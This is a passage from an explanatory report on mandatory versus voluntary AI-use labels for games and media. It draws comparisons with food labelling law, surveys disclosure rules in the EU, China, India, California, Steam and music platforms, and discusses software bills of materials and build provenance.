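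A voluntary AI label invites the same selection, because developers who used no AI have more reason to display it than those whose whole game would rate "auto". Keaney and colleagues could measure the selection only because they could calculate the missing stars, mostly from the compulsory nutrition panel and ingredients list. Unlabelled games carry no comparable information from which to work out the missing AI ratings.

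Manufacturers often object that changing a label is expensive, and another Australian label can be used to test this. From 2016 the government phased in a new country-of-origin label, which was compulsory for most foods by July 2018 but optional for some, such as confectionery and soft drinks. Jones, Maganja and colleagues (2024), in *Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia*, photographed packets in four large supermarket chains each year and compared use of the origin label with use of the stars. By 2023 the origin label was on 93% of the foods that had to carry it and 48% of those that didn't. Stars were on 39%.

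The compulsory origin label also spread quickly, from 16% of the relevant foods in 2017 to 77% in 2018 and 91% in 2019. In 2023, half of the products eligible for both labels carried the origin label but no star rating. Their manufacturers had already reprinted the packets, so the cost of printing can't have been the main obstacle to adding the rating.

Comparing stars with origin labels isn't entirely fair, because a low rating puts shoppers off and "Made in Australia" usually doesn't. A fairer comparison is between origin labels where they were compulsory and where they were optional. The gap is still 45 percentage points, although the foods in the two groups differ.

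In February 2026 the Food Ministers' Meeting (2026) decided by majority to ask for a formal proposal to make Health Stars compulsory. The ministers were concerned that low uptake had limited the system's effectiveness and undermined consumer trust. The AFGC, the Australian food industry's trade body, supports clear information on the front of packets but warns that a mandate would be a significant change across the whole system (*FSANZ Call for Submissions 1P1067*, 2026).

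The regulator, Food Standards Australia New Zealand (FSANZ), is holding a second consultation on a draft rule until 23 December 2026. The rule would fix the design of the symbol, its position on the packet and the formula for calculating the stars. FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating system* proposes at least three years for companies to comply and a separate two-year period for selling old stock. So even if ministers approved the rule in 2027, packets without stars could remain on shelves until about 2032. The ministers met again on 4 December 2026 but announced no final decision. According to FoodProcessing's *Food Ministers' Meeting in December*, they are planning a publicity campaign for early 2027 to explain that the stars are for comparing similar foods.

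### When a laboratory cannot find the answer

One line of the US nutrition panel already describes how a food was made. Since the 2016 revision, the panel has listed added sugars separately from total sugars. A laboratory that finds 12 g of sugar in a snack can't tell whether the manufacturer added 8 g of it or all 12 g came from raisins, because the sugars are chemically the same.

The FDA therefore relies on manufacturers' records for this line. The 2016 rules require manufacturers to keep records that support such declarations (The George Institute, 2024). According to ReciPal, a company that sells nutrition-label software, manufacturers must keep these records for two years after the food enters interstate commerce and show them to the FDA on request.

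The food label closest to an AI label is the US disclosure for bioengineered food, which most people call genetically modified. Congress required it in 2016, and the USDA wrote the detailed rule in 2018. Testing can't always verify the label, because refining can remove every detectable trace of the modification. Sugar from modified beets and sugar from ordinary ones, for example, may be indistinguishable in laboratory tests.

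The USDA exempted food in which modified genetic material was undetectable. A manufacturer could use the exemption without testing every batch if it kept records showing that the ingredient came from a source that wasn't bioengineered, that it had gone through a refining process validated to make the material undetectable, or that tests had found none. For a bottle of refined oil, records of the refining process were enough. The USDA can audit the records and publish what it finds, but the 2016 law gives it no power to fine a company or order a recall for a missing disclosure.

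In 2020 a group of retailers and consumer organisations sued over the USDA's bioengineered food disclosure rule. A district court upheld most of the rule, and both sides appealed (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* on 31 October 2025 and unanimously rejected the exemption for highly refined foods.

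The court's reasoning is relevant to anyone drafting an AI rule. The law covers food that contains modified genetic material, but the USDA had treated undetectable material as absent. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grocers Succeed in Bioengineered Food Label Exemption Appeal* (2025), the court found that this sidestepped questions about detection methods. A more sensitive test might find material that today's test misses, even though the food has not changed.

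The court left the USDA another way to exempt some refined foods. According to Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025), the law separately lets the department set an amount of bioengineered material below which a food needs no disclosure, and the department could base that amount on the limit of detection. The food would still be bioengineered under the law's broad definition. The exemption would be a threshold the USDA had chosen, and the department could no longer present it as a finding that the food contained no modified genetic material.

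The court also told the district court to strike down the provisions that let companies disclose through a QR code or a text message. Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025) explains that the old rule stays in force until the district court issues its orders and the USDA writes new rules. A timetable for the new rules has since begun to emerge, according to Mondaq's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*.

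If the USDA does not replace the exemption with a threshold, makers of refined oil and sugar will have to disclose the use of modified crops, which no laboratory can confirm from the product. An auditor would need to trace the ingredient back to the crop through paperwork, which is possible because several separate businesses handle it and each has its own invoices. A manufacturer passing off modified soya as ordinary soya would need its suppliers' records to match its claim.

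### What AI labels could borrow

A fixed format would stop the same honest developers from publishing "auto" under one scheme and "moderate" under another. A regulator could choose one scale and one position on the store page so that players could compare games. Players would still have to learn to read the scale. After more than a decade of Health Stars, consumer research for the ministers found that many people misunderstood which foods the stars were meant to compare.

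A rule could also create an equivalent of the defined serving by requiring developers to count finished items that reach the player, separately for images, text and sound. If *The Ferry House* has 40 backgrounds and a generator made all of them, the entry is 40 out of 40. If a machine translated every line of the Japanese text, the entry for Japanese is 100%. Two honest people would arrive at the same figures, though they might choose differently between "assist" and "pair". The count would miss a lot, such as whether the one generated picture in a book is its cover. It also wouldn't settle how to count a background that an artist had half repainted. Food regulators accept similar gaps, since a calorie figure doesn't measure taste or freshness.

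Penalties for false food labels can also apply to AI labels, because a false label can be punished however it is discovered. A former colleague might report it, or someone might find a leftover prompt in the game's files. The law wouldn't have to make every developer declare. The FDA's 1973 rules applied to manufacturers who added nutrients or made nutritional claims, and a similar AI rule could begin with sellers who advertise their work as human-made. They would have to complete the full label and be liable for any false statements in it. This would do little about sellers who say nothing about AI, but it would make a false "No AI" tag riskier.

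Laboratory tests can check a food label, but testing the product cannot check an AI label unless the AI runs while someone plays. An inspector could buy 12 copies of *The Ferry House* from 12 different customers, but the files would be identical and nothing in the script would show who or what drafted it. The closest equivalent to a laboratory test is an AI detector. A food regulator can write a 20% tolerance into law because chemists know how much their methods vary, but a detector's error rate depends on the kind of text and on which model wrote it, and developers keep releasing new models. A false alarm would also accuse an honest writer of breaking the law.

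A compulsory AI label would therefore have to work like the added-sugars line, with records, occasional audits and penalties for false entries. Developers could keep drafts, project files and receipts for paid tools. But a sugar refinery buys its beets from suppliers who have their own records of the sale, whereas the script of *The Ferry House* never left its author's laptop. If she had used a free chatbot and deleted the conversation, an auditor would find a finished script and no sign of the tool. The auditor could demand earlier drafts, but she could produce those with the chatbot too.

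Record-keeping would also be a heavier burden for two people than for a food company. England's menu rule applies only to businesses with more than 250 employees. A similar exemption for AI labels would cover the developers of *The Ferry House* and many other independent makers, so their customers would still have to rely on what the makers tell them.

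## Laws and store rules that already require AI use to be declared

The European Union's AI Act has no exemption for small studios, but it requires almost nothing of the developers of *The Ferry House*. It requires visible labels on content that could deceive people about the real world, which doesn't include a painted harbour in an adventure game. China and India go further by requiring platforms to check what uploaders declare. The strictest rules for ordinary games and songs come from stores and streaming services.

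### The European Union: marks and labels

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides transparency obligations between providers and deployers. A provider, such as the maker of an image generator, develops an AI system and puts it on the EU market. A deployer uses the system professionally. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who posts AI images for fun is not a deployer, but someone who regularly earns money that way is. Two people who use AI to make a game they sell would therefore count as deployers.

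Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to mark generated images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them, and to offer a way to detect the mark. The deployer must visibly label deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without a special tool. Article 50 does not require any store or platform to compare the deployer's self-declared label with the mark made by the provider's tool.

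Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition doesn't depend on how much AI was used. In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) gives invented forests and castles in video games as examples of content that isn't a deepfake. AI voices for fictional characters aren't deepfakes either, if nobody is deceived about who is speaking. An AI-generated fantasy novel also needs no label, because it doesn't inform the public. The developers of *The Ferry House* could therefore sell the game across the EU without mentioning the generated backgrounds or the unchecked Japanese.

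The rule for public-interest text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must deal with the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check isn't enough. The guidelines give the example of a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed, which would need a label. Because of this exception, the lack of a label on a European news article doesn't show that a person wrote it.

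A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The maker must still disclose them, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The guidelines' examples include films with digital replicas of dead actors, games that simulate real people, and AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's style. The disclosure could go in a film's opening credits or in the description on a game's store page. If a work is both creative and informative, as a documentary may be, the ordinary duty applies.

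The guidelines exclude anything written in a programming language from Article 50's marking duty, along with configuration files and the comments that form part of the code. The labelling duty doesn't cover code either, because it applies only to deepfakes and public-interest text. Providers also don't have to mark single words, interface labels or material that stays inside a studio's production process.

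A separate rule covers AI that runs during play. The provider of a system that talks to people must tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's example of an obvious case is an AI-driven character in a single-player game, provided that children and other vulnerable players would also realise it is AI.

### The EU code, its icons and its penalties

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, describes how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. For images, audio, video and formatted documents, providers who sign must add both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because metadata is easy to remove. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long, because current methods can't reliably watermark shorter text.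 A token is a word or part of a word. A translation service that handled the script of *The Ferry House* one line at a time would rarely produce 200 tokens at once.

The final code offers deployers three free icons. One has the word "generated" beside the letters "AI", one has the word "modified", and the third has only "AI", to which deployers can add an explanation. The Commission tested designs on users in several member states and found that an explicit word such as "modified" made the icon clearer and easier to notice. Deployers may use their own label instead if the letters "AI" are its main element.

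By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The 103 signatories to the providers' part include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

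The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, gave providers until 2 December to start marking output from generative systems that were already on the market before 2 August. That period has now ended. Deployers got no extension, although nobody has to label deepfakes made before August.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a studio with a turnover of €50,000 could be fined at most €1,500.

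Nobody approves the labels in advance. An inspector can easily see that a fake video of a politician has no icon. An unlabelled article is harder to check, because the inspector would need to establish that AI wrote it and that nobody reviewed it properly. The code asks publishers outside the regulated media to describe their review arrangements, but it doesn't require them to record each review. An inspector may find a sound policy but no evidence of whether an editor followed it for the article in question.

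The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to manage the risks of realistic fakes, and labelling is one of its suggested measures. Sekwenz examined the database in which platforms must explain their moderation decisions, and found that they filed about 153 million explanations under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were for removals and only 1.4 million were for labels. Platforms may apply many labels without filing an explanation, so the figures don't show how much content is labelled.

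### China: confirmed, possible and suspected

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them alongside a compulsory technical standard. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and set no minimum amount of AI use.

The company that runs an AI tool must write a hidden label into each file's metadata, with the provider's name and a reference number for the content. If the output could confuse people, the company must also add a visible or audible label. Anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it using the platform's labelling function.

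The platform has to check the file as well as ask the uploader, and the wording of the public label depends on which evidence it has:

| Hidden label in the metadata? | Did the uploader declare AI? | Other evidence | What the public label must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | None needed | The content is AI-generated |
| No | Yes | None needed | The content may be AI-generated |
| No | No | The platform detects a visible AI label or other traces | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

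If any of the three kinds of evidence is present, the platform writes its finding into the file's metadata, with its own name and a reference number, so the next platform can read it. Otherwise, it adds nothing.

Suppose the developers of *The Ferry House* post one of their backgrounds on a Chinese video site. If the file still has the generator's metadata, the site tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If an image editor has stripped the metadata but the developers declare the AI use, the site tells viewers only that the picture *may* be AI-generated. One plausible reason for the caution is that a declaration can be false in either direction. For example, someone might declare genuine footage of police violence AI-generated to discredit it.

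The three Chinese grades describe how good the evidence of AI use is, whereas the levels in AI-DECLARATION.md and the REAL rating describe how much the AI did. A photograph in which AI replaced the sky and a picture generated entirely from a prompt could both carry the "confirmed" label. The Chinese grades are probably more useful to a viewer who wants to know whether a video is real, but they would not help a player who wants to know whether a person wrote a game's script.

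The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. A user may ask an AI company for output without the visible label, but the company must first make the user's responsibilities clear in its agreement and must keep a log of the request for at least six months. An investigator could consult this log even if the user had deleted everything. The log would supply some of the evidence missing from the earlier example of a writer who erased a chatbot conversation, but only if the writer had asked for unlabelled output.

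App stores have a narrower duty. They must ask developers whether an app offers AI generation to its users and, if so, check the developer's material on labelling. Developers would have to answer yes for a game that calls a language model during play, but not for one that has AI-made backgrounds and no AI running inside it.

The Measures contain no fines of their own. They leave penalties to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities, which act under other Chinese laws.

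### India: a declaration before publication

India amended its IT rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The main duty falls on social media services with more than five million registered users in India. Before such a service publishes a post, it must:

1. ask the uploader to declare whether the post contains synthetically generated information;
2. use technical measures, which may include automated tools, to verify the answer;
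3. display a clear label if either the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic.

India's threshold is much closer to the EU's than to China's. Its rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual content created or altered by computer to appear real, showing a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. The definition does not cover text on its own. The rules also exclude good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, and the routine preparation of documents and training materials. A stylised background from *The Ferry House* would need no declaration, but a trailer with realistic generated footage of a ferry sinking in a real harbour would.

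Companies that offer tools for making such content must label the output and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Platforms must not let users remove the label or the metadata. A draft from October 2025 would have required the label to fill at least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of an audio clip. The government dropped that requirement from the final rules and asks instead for a prominent label.

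A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that normally stops people from suing it over what users post. For a large platform, that could cost far more than a fixed fine. The rules set no comparable penalty for labelling a genuine video as synthetic, so a cautious company will tend to set its detection system to flag too much.

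In India, an uploader's honest declaration is enough for the full label, whatever the metadata contains, whereas in China a declaration alone leads only to a label saying that the content "may be" AI-generated. In both countries, the platform's own check is the safeguard against uploaders who lie. It catches the lie if the tool's metadata is intact. If the metadata is gone, the platform has to rely on detection, and neither country's rules set a maximum error rate for that.

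### California

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The law does not cover text. It places no duty on the person who publishes the result, so it creates records made by the tool but does not require a self-declaration. It also exempts services that offer only video games, films or television not made by their users.

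The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026. From January 2027 the amended law also requires large platforms to show users the origin data that a file carries.

### Steam's rule

Valve began to require AI disclosures on Steam on 9 January 2024. Its rule separates content that developers generate with AI while making the game from content that AI generates as people play. For the second kind, developers must also describe the safeguards that stop the AI from producing illegal material. The January 2026 revision narrowed the rule to what players see and hear.

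The disclosure is a short statement in the developer's own words. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a page on a game-discovery site, sorts these statements by what the developers used AI for. Among the 17,797 disclosing games released since the rule began, the most common uses were:

| Use of AI | Share of disclosing games |
|---|---|
| 2D images | 65.9% |
| Marketing material | 29.0% |
| Music | 17.5% |
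| Translation | 17.0% |
| Code | 14.1% |
| Writing | 13.7% |

A game can appear in several rows. Another 6.3% of the statements name no specific use. Only 2.2% mention AI that runs during play, the one use a Valve reviewer could reliably observe.

### What the Steam count can and cannot show

The share of new games with a disclosure has risen steeply. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 releases, in which the share rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, a separate count by an independent database, shows the same trend by year of release:

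| Year of release | Games with a disclosure | Games without one | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 12,364 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 1,892 | 14,963 | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 3,891 | 15,509 | 20.1% |
| 2026, so far | 12,611 | 18,134 | 41.0% |

The number of disclosures more than tripled even though Valve narrowed its rule in January 2026, which should have reduced the number if nothing else had changed. Developers may be using AI more, more willing to admit it, or more aware of the rule, but the count doesn't show which of these caused the increase.

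GaugeDB had already recorded about 11,300 more Steam releases for 2026 than for all of 2025, and 77% of the additional releases were games with an AI disclosure. The number of games without one also rose, whereas it would probably have fallen if established developers had simply switched to AI. The figures fit better with AI helping people release games that would not otherwise have existed, although other things may also have drawn new developers to Steam.

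Developers have little reason to declare AI use that never happened, so 49.9% is probably close to a minimum for the share of October's releases made with some AI. The share that Valve's rules required to disclose AI use could be lower, because some developers declare more than they have to. In We Love It's count, 5.2% of disclosures mention brainstorming or prototyping, which may leave nothing in the finished game.

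The other half of October's releases came from developers who used no AI, used it only in ways that Valve exempts, or should have declared it and didn't. GaugeDB warns that a game without a disclosure may still contain AI. The count of disclosures also doesn't measure how much AI a game contains, so a developer who generated one promotional banner adds as much to the total as one who generated the entire game.

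The figure also depends on which games are counted. Washenko (2026), in *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos have a generative AI*, reported that about a fifth of the demos in Steam's June festival of forthcoming games carried an AI disclosure. We Love It found a disclosure on 21.3% of all unreleased games. Both figures are about half of GaugeDB's 41% for games released in 2026. The difference may arise because developers add the disclosure shortly before launch, or because the games that reach release differ from those still in development. GaugeDB also leaves out 9,368 games that it couldn't check, mainly because their store pages are adult-only and require a login, or no longer exist.

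Players have discovered some undeclared AI use from traces in the games themselves. Activision released *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* in October 2024. That December, players pointed to a picture of a zombie Santa Claus with too many fingers, and a disclosure appeared on the game's Steam page in February 2025. The Steam page for *The Alters* carried no disclosure when players found what looked like a chatbot's reply on a background screen in the game in June 2025. Its developer, 11 bit studios, admitted that it had left the placeholder text in by mistake and had also used AI for some last-minute translations.

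In both cases the evidence was an obvious slip that the studio could have removed before release. Players would have found nothing in competently edited AI text, so these cases show that omissions happen but not how many there are.

### Apple Music and YouTube

In March 2026 Apple Music introduced tags that record labels and distributors could attach to the music they supplied. Separate tags cover the recording, the composition, the artwork and the music video, and each applies when AI generated a material portion of that part. Apple let suppliers decide what counted as material. The tags cover more than the recording industry's own two marks, which leave out composition and artwork.

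Apple's tags were optional at first and became compulsory in August. In mid-October, The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music* still described Apple's visible labels as expected in the near future. Suppliers may therefore have to declare AI use months before listeners can see the declaration.

YouTube Music announced its own labels in October 2026. They will mark songs made with AI, including those whose composition and vocals were created by a generative model, and will also appear when such a song is used in a video on the main YouTube app. YouTube will identify the songs using its own technology and information from its music partners. Spotify's labels, introduced a few months earlier, rely on artists and their representatives to report AI use. Bandcamp banned AI music in January instead of labelling it.

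Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to declare realistic content that they altered or generated, such as a video that makes a real person appear to say something they never said or shows a fake tornado approaching a real town. Cartoons, obvious fantasy and AI help with scripts or captions are exempt. If a creator doesn't declare realistic AI content, YouTube can add the label itself. Creators who repeatedly fail to declare it risk having the video removed or losing their share of advertising revenue.

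YouTube's threshold for video resembles the EU's test for deepfakes, because both concern whether viewers could mistake the content for reality. YouTube's music label has a different purpose, since someone listening to an AI-generated song may not be deceived about any person or event but may still want to know whether a human sang it. Steam's rule and Apple's tags also serve buyers who care how a work was made, and they cover many works that the EU's visible labels don't.

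| Rule | Who has the duty | Threshold | Check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking | AI provider | Generated or substantially altered images, audio, video or text; code exempt | National authorities, on complaint or their own initiative | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, labelling | Professional user of AI | Deepfakes, and public-interest text without human review | As above | As above |
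| China | AI provider, uploader and platform | Any AI-generated content | Platform reads metadata and looks for traces | Penalties under other laws |
| India | Uploader and large platform; AI tool companies | Realistic audio or visual content | Platform verifies before publication | Platform can lose its safe harbour |
| California | AI provider with over a million monthly users | Generated images, video and audio | State and local government lawyers can sue | $5,000 per violation per day |
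| Steam | Game developer | AI content that players see or hear | Valve's staff compare the answers with the game | Valve can refuse to sell the game |
| Apple Music | Record label or distributor | A material portion of a recording, composition, artwork or video | Supplier's own judgement under the March rules | None announced with the March tags |
| YouTube, video | Creator | Realistic altered or generated content | YouTube's own tools, file metadata and detection | Label added by YouTube; removal or lost revenue for repeat cases |
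| YouTube Music | YouTube, with data from music partners | AI-generated songs | YouTube's own technology | Label added by YouTube |

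## The case for records made by tools: software bills of materials

By the time the developers of *The Ferry House* fill in Steam's survey, they may have forgotten which functions they pasted in from the coding assistant. Supporters of tool-made records want software to record such details during development, and they cite the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components, as a model.

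SBOMs exist because programmers reuse so much of each other's code. They build on libraries, packages of ready-made code that usually depend on further libraries. Balliu, Baudry and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java*, describe the serious flaw that came to light in 2021 in Log4j, a logging library that a great many Java programs contain. Companies had to make a slow and expensive search for the affected programs. With an SBOM for each program, they could have looked the library up in a list. Balliu and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect people to write such lists by hand, since a modern program can have hundreds of components.

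*Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis, 2026) makes a similar case for recording which code came from AI. A company could use the record to trace a fault that appears long after the code was written, and reviewers could use it to decide where to look, because people and AI make different kinds of mistakes. But programmers use AI in so many ways that data about its use is typically hard to obtain.

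### A sample entry

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. A shortened CycloneDX file for the game might look like this, with an invented sound library as the only component:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
    "authors": [{ "name": "The Ferry House developers" }],
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "build" }],
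    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "game",
      "name": "the-ferry-house",
      "version": "1.0.0"
    }
  },
  "components": [{
    "type": "library",
    "bom-ref": "sound",
    "name": "example-sound-library",
    "version": "3.2.1",
    "supplier": { "name": "Example Audio Project" },
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...41ab" }]
  }],
  "dependencies": [{ "ref": "game", "dependsOn": ["sound"] }]
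}
```

The last line records that the game depends on the sound library. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the library's file. Anyone with a copy of the file can repeat the calculation, and changing a single character in the file gives a different result. The "authors" entry names whoever produced the SBOM, who may not be the maker of the software.

The "lifecycles" entry gives the generation context, which is the stage at which the tool ran. The stage matters because it affects what the tool can detect. A tool that runs before the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, can't determine exactly what will end up in the game, while some information about components may be lost by the time the build is finished.

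### The minimum elements of 2021 and 2026

In 2021 a US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published a list of what every SBOM should contain. CISA and 17 partner organisations replaced it on 29 July 2026:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | 7 | 17 |
| About each component | Supplier, name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship | Producer (instead of supplier), name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship, licence, hash value, hash algorithm |
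| About the SBOM | Author, timestamp | Author, timestamp, author's signature, name and version of the format, name and version of the tool, generation context, version of the SBOM |
| How deep the list goes | Top-level dependencies | All components, including the dependencies of dependencies |

Neither list is law. They give buyers something to ask for and suppliers something to aim at.

SBOMs can also mark what their authors don't know. In version 2.3 of SPDX, the value NONE in a licence field means the author looked and concluded there was no licence. NOASSERTION means the author isn't making a claim, whether because the evidence was unclear, because nobody looked, or because the author chose not to answer. CISA's rule that authors must distinguish unknown from withheld information therefore requires more than NOASSERTION alone. Version 3 can mark gaps in whole lists as well as in single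 fields, and ISO/IEC's draft of it includes a vocabulary for stating whether a set of relationships is complete.

CISA became stricter about missing information while drafting the new list. *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), the draft for public comment, allowed an SBOM author to use a file's creation date if the version number was missing. The instruction in the final document is to mark the version as unknown.

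An AI label could borrow these values, which would reduce the confusion over blank entries in AI declaration formats. The developers of *The Ferry House* could enter NONE for AI use in the English script, and NOASSERTION for the automated tests if they no longer remembered who or what wrote the tests.

### The European duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, which would probably include commercial games, to put an SBOM in the product's technical documentation. The Act entered into force in December 2024, and the SBOM requirement applies from 11 December 2027.

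Under the Act, an SBOM has to cover only the top-level dependencies, which is less than CISA asks for. Manufacturers must show it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so a player would probably never see it. In the United States, a January 2026 government memorandum lets federal agencies write contracts that require a current SBOM on request, but doesn't oblige them to, according to the news site TechInformed.

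### How complete automatic lists are

Balliu and colleagues tested whether tools produce correct SBOMs. They ran six generators on 26 open-source Java projects and compared the results with the dependency list from Maven, the system that builds the projects. Of the 156 runs, 37 failed or produced a list with no dependencies. For the others, the researchers measured precision, the share of listed dependencies that were correct, and recall, the share of real dependencies that were listed.

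The best generator, Build-Info-Go, had 94% precision and 87% recall. OpenRewrite had the highest precision, 96%, but found only 39% of the dependencies. The weakest, jbom, sometimes copied a placeholder such as "${guava.version}" into the SBOM instead of the version number. For one project with 41 dependencies, all six tools correctly identified the same 20.

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what belongs on the list. OpenRewrite leaves out libraries that developers use only for testing. Customers don't receive these libraries, but a malicious one could insert harmful code into the program while developers build it. Makers of AI labels face a similar choice about whether to count a coding assistant that leaves nothing visible to players.

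Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested newer tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. Each project had a lockfile, a file in which the package manager (the program that installs libraries) writes down the exact version of everything it installs. The researchers counted how many of the packages in the lockfiles each tool reported:

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
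|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Syft and Trivy did badly on JavaScript mainly because they exclude development libraries, although neither does so consistently. Syft leaves them out for one package manager and includes them for another. Even cdxgen missed some packages because it skips any folder named "examples". Prado and colleagues conclude that better programming can't fix many of these differences, because the standards don't define which dependencies belong in an SBOM. They warn that once the European duty applies, a company's choice of tool could leave it in breach of the law without anyone noticing.

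When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which look just like the SBOM of a program with no outside components. CISA wants customers to be able to treat an unlisted component as absent, so a customer searching an empty list for a vulnerable library would wrongly conclude that the program was safe.

Missing entries can also make an SBOM look better than it is. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, examined the SBOMs that GitHub generates for 10,000 popular repositories in ten programming languages. None met the 2021 minimum, because none named any supplier. Every indirect dependency listed had a version number, but when GitHub has no version number for a component, it leaves out everything that component depends on, so the entries that would have had gaps never appear.

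Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six tools on 3,287 repositories and compared the tools' results in pairs. On average, two tools agreed on 8% of packages for C and C++, 10% for Python and 13% for Java. Agreement ranged from 0.01% for one pair on Python to 64% for another on Java, so a buyer who picked two similar tools would see much less disagreement. All six tools filled in every field their format required, but those fields mostly describe the SBOM file itself. When the researchers checked package details against a hand-verified set of 100 Python projects, fewer than 20% of the licences were right. The main gaps remained when they repeated the comparison a year later with the tools' October 2025 versions.

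SBOMs can also omit the relationships between components. *No Edges, No Verdict* (2026), a study of 78,000 SBOMs, reports that one tool recorded no dependency graph in any of its 4,630 documents.

These results are hard to reconcile with CISA's explanation for dropping the 2021 rule on tolerating mistakes. CISA says the technology has improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". That is a fair description of cdxgen working from a lockfile, but not of Trivy on a JavaScript project. The 2026 guidance contains no test for missing components, as TechInformed reported. It puts the accuracy, coverage and completeness of an SBOM outside its scope, and suggests that organisations look for unlisted components in source code repositories or with binary analysis, which examines the finished program. The new signature field shows who signed the SBOM and that nobody has changed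 it since, but not whether the list is correct.

The best scores support the case for tool-made records, within limits. A package manager needs an exact list of libraries, the lockfile, to install them, and if the list is wrong, the program may not build. The lockfile is reliable because developers need it for their own work, whether or not anyone asks for an SBOM.

### Signed build provenance

Build provenance is a record of how a program came to exist, including the source code that went into it and the system that built it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, ranks such records by how hard they are to fake. For *The Ferry House*, its build levels would work like this:

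- **Level 0**: there is no record, so a customer has only the developers' word for where the game came from.
- **Level 1**: the developers' build process writes a record automatically. This helps them catch mistakes, but they could edit the record before publishing it.
- **Level 2**: a hosted build service builds the game and signs the record. If the developers change the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches.
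- **Level 3**: the service also keeps each build separate from the others and keeps its signing key out of reach of the developers' own build instructions. They can't easily forge the record during the build either.

Self-declared AI labels rank lowest on this scale. A form that a coding assistant filled in automatically would roughly match Level 1, because the developers could still change the answers.

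But even a Level 3 record, which would show that the game on sale came from a particular version of the source code, wouldn't show whether AI wrote that code. If the developers had pasted in a function from a chatbot, it would already be part of the source code, and the build service would process it like the rest. SLSA's newer source levels cover how changes enter a project, and the highest requires a second person to approve each change, but both people could be relying on AI.

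The TODO Group (2026), a network of people who run companies' open-source programmes, describes what an auditor might want to know months after a project accepts a change from an AI agent, including which models and instructions the contributor used, what checks the project ran and who approved the result. The group gives the tool OpenFab as an example of how signed statements and approval records could provide this information. An organisation that controls its own development systems could require such records, but two people working on their own laptops would have to choose to keep them.

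### Why an "SBOM for AI" is different

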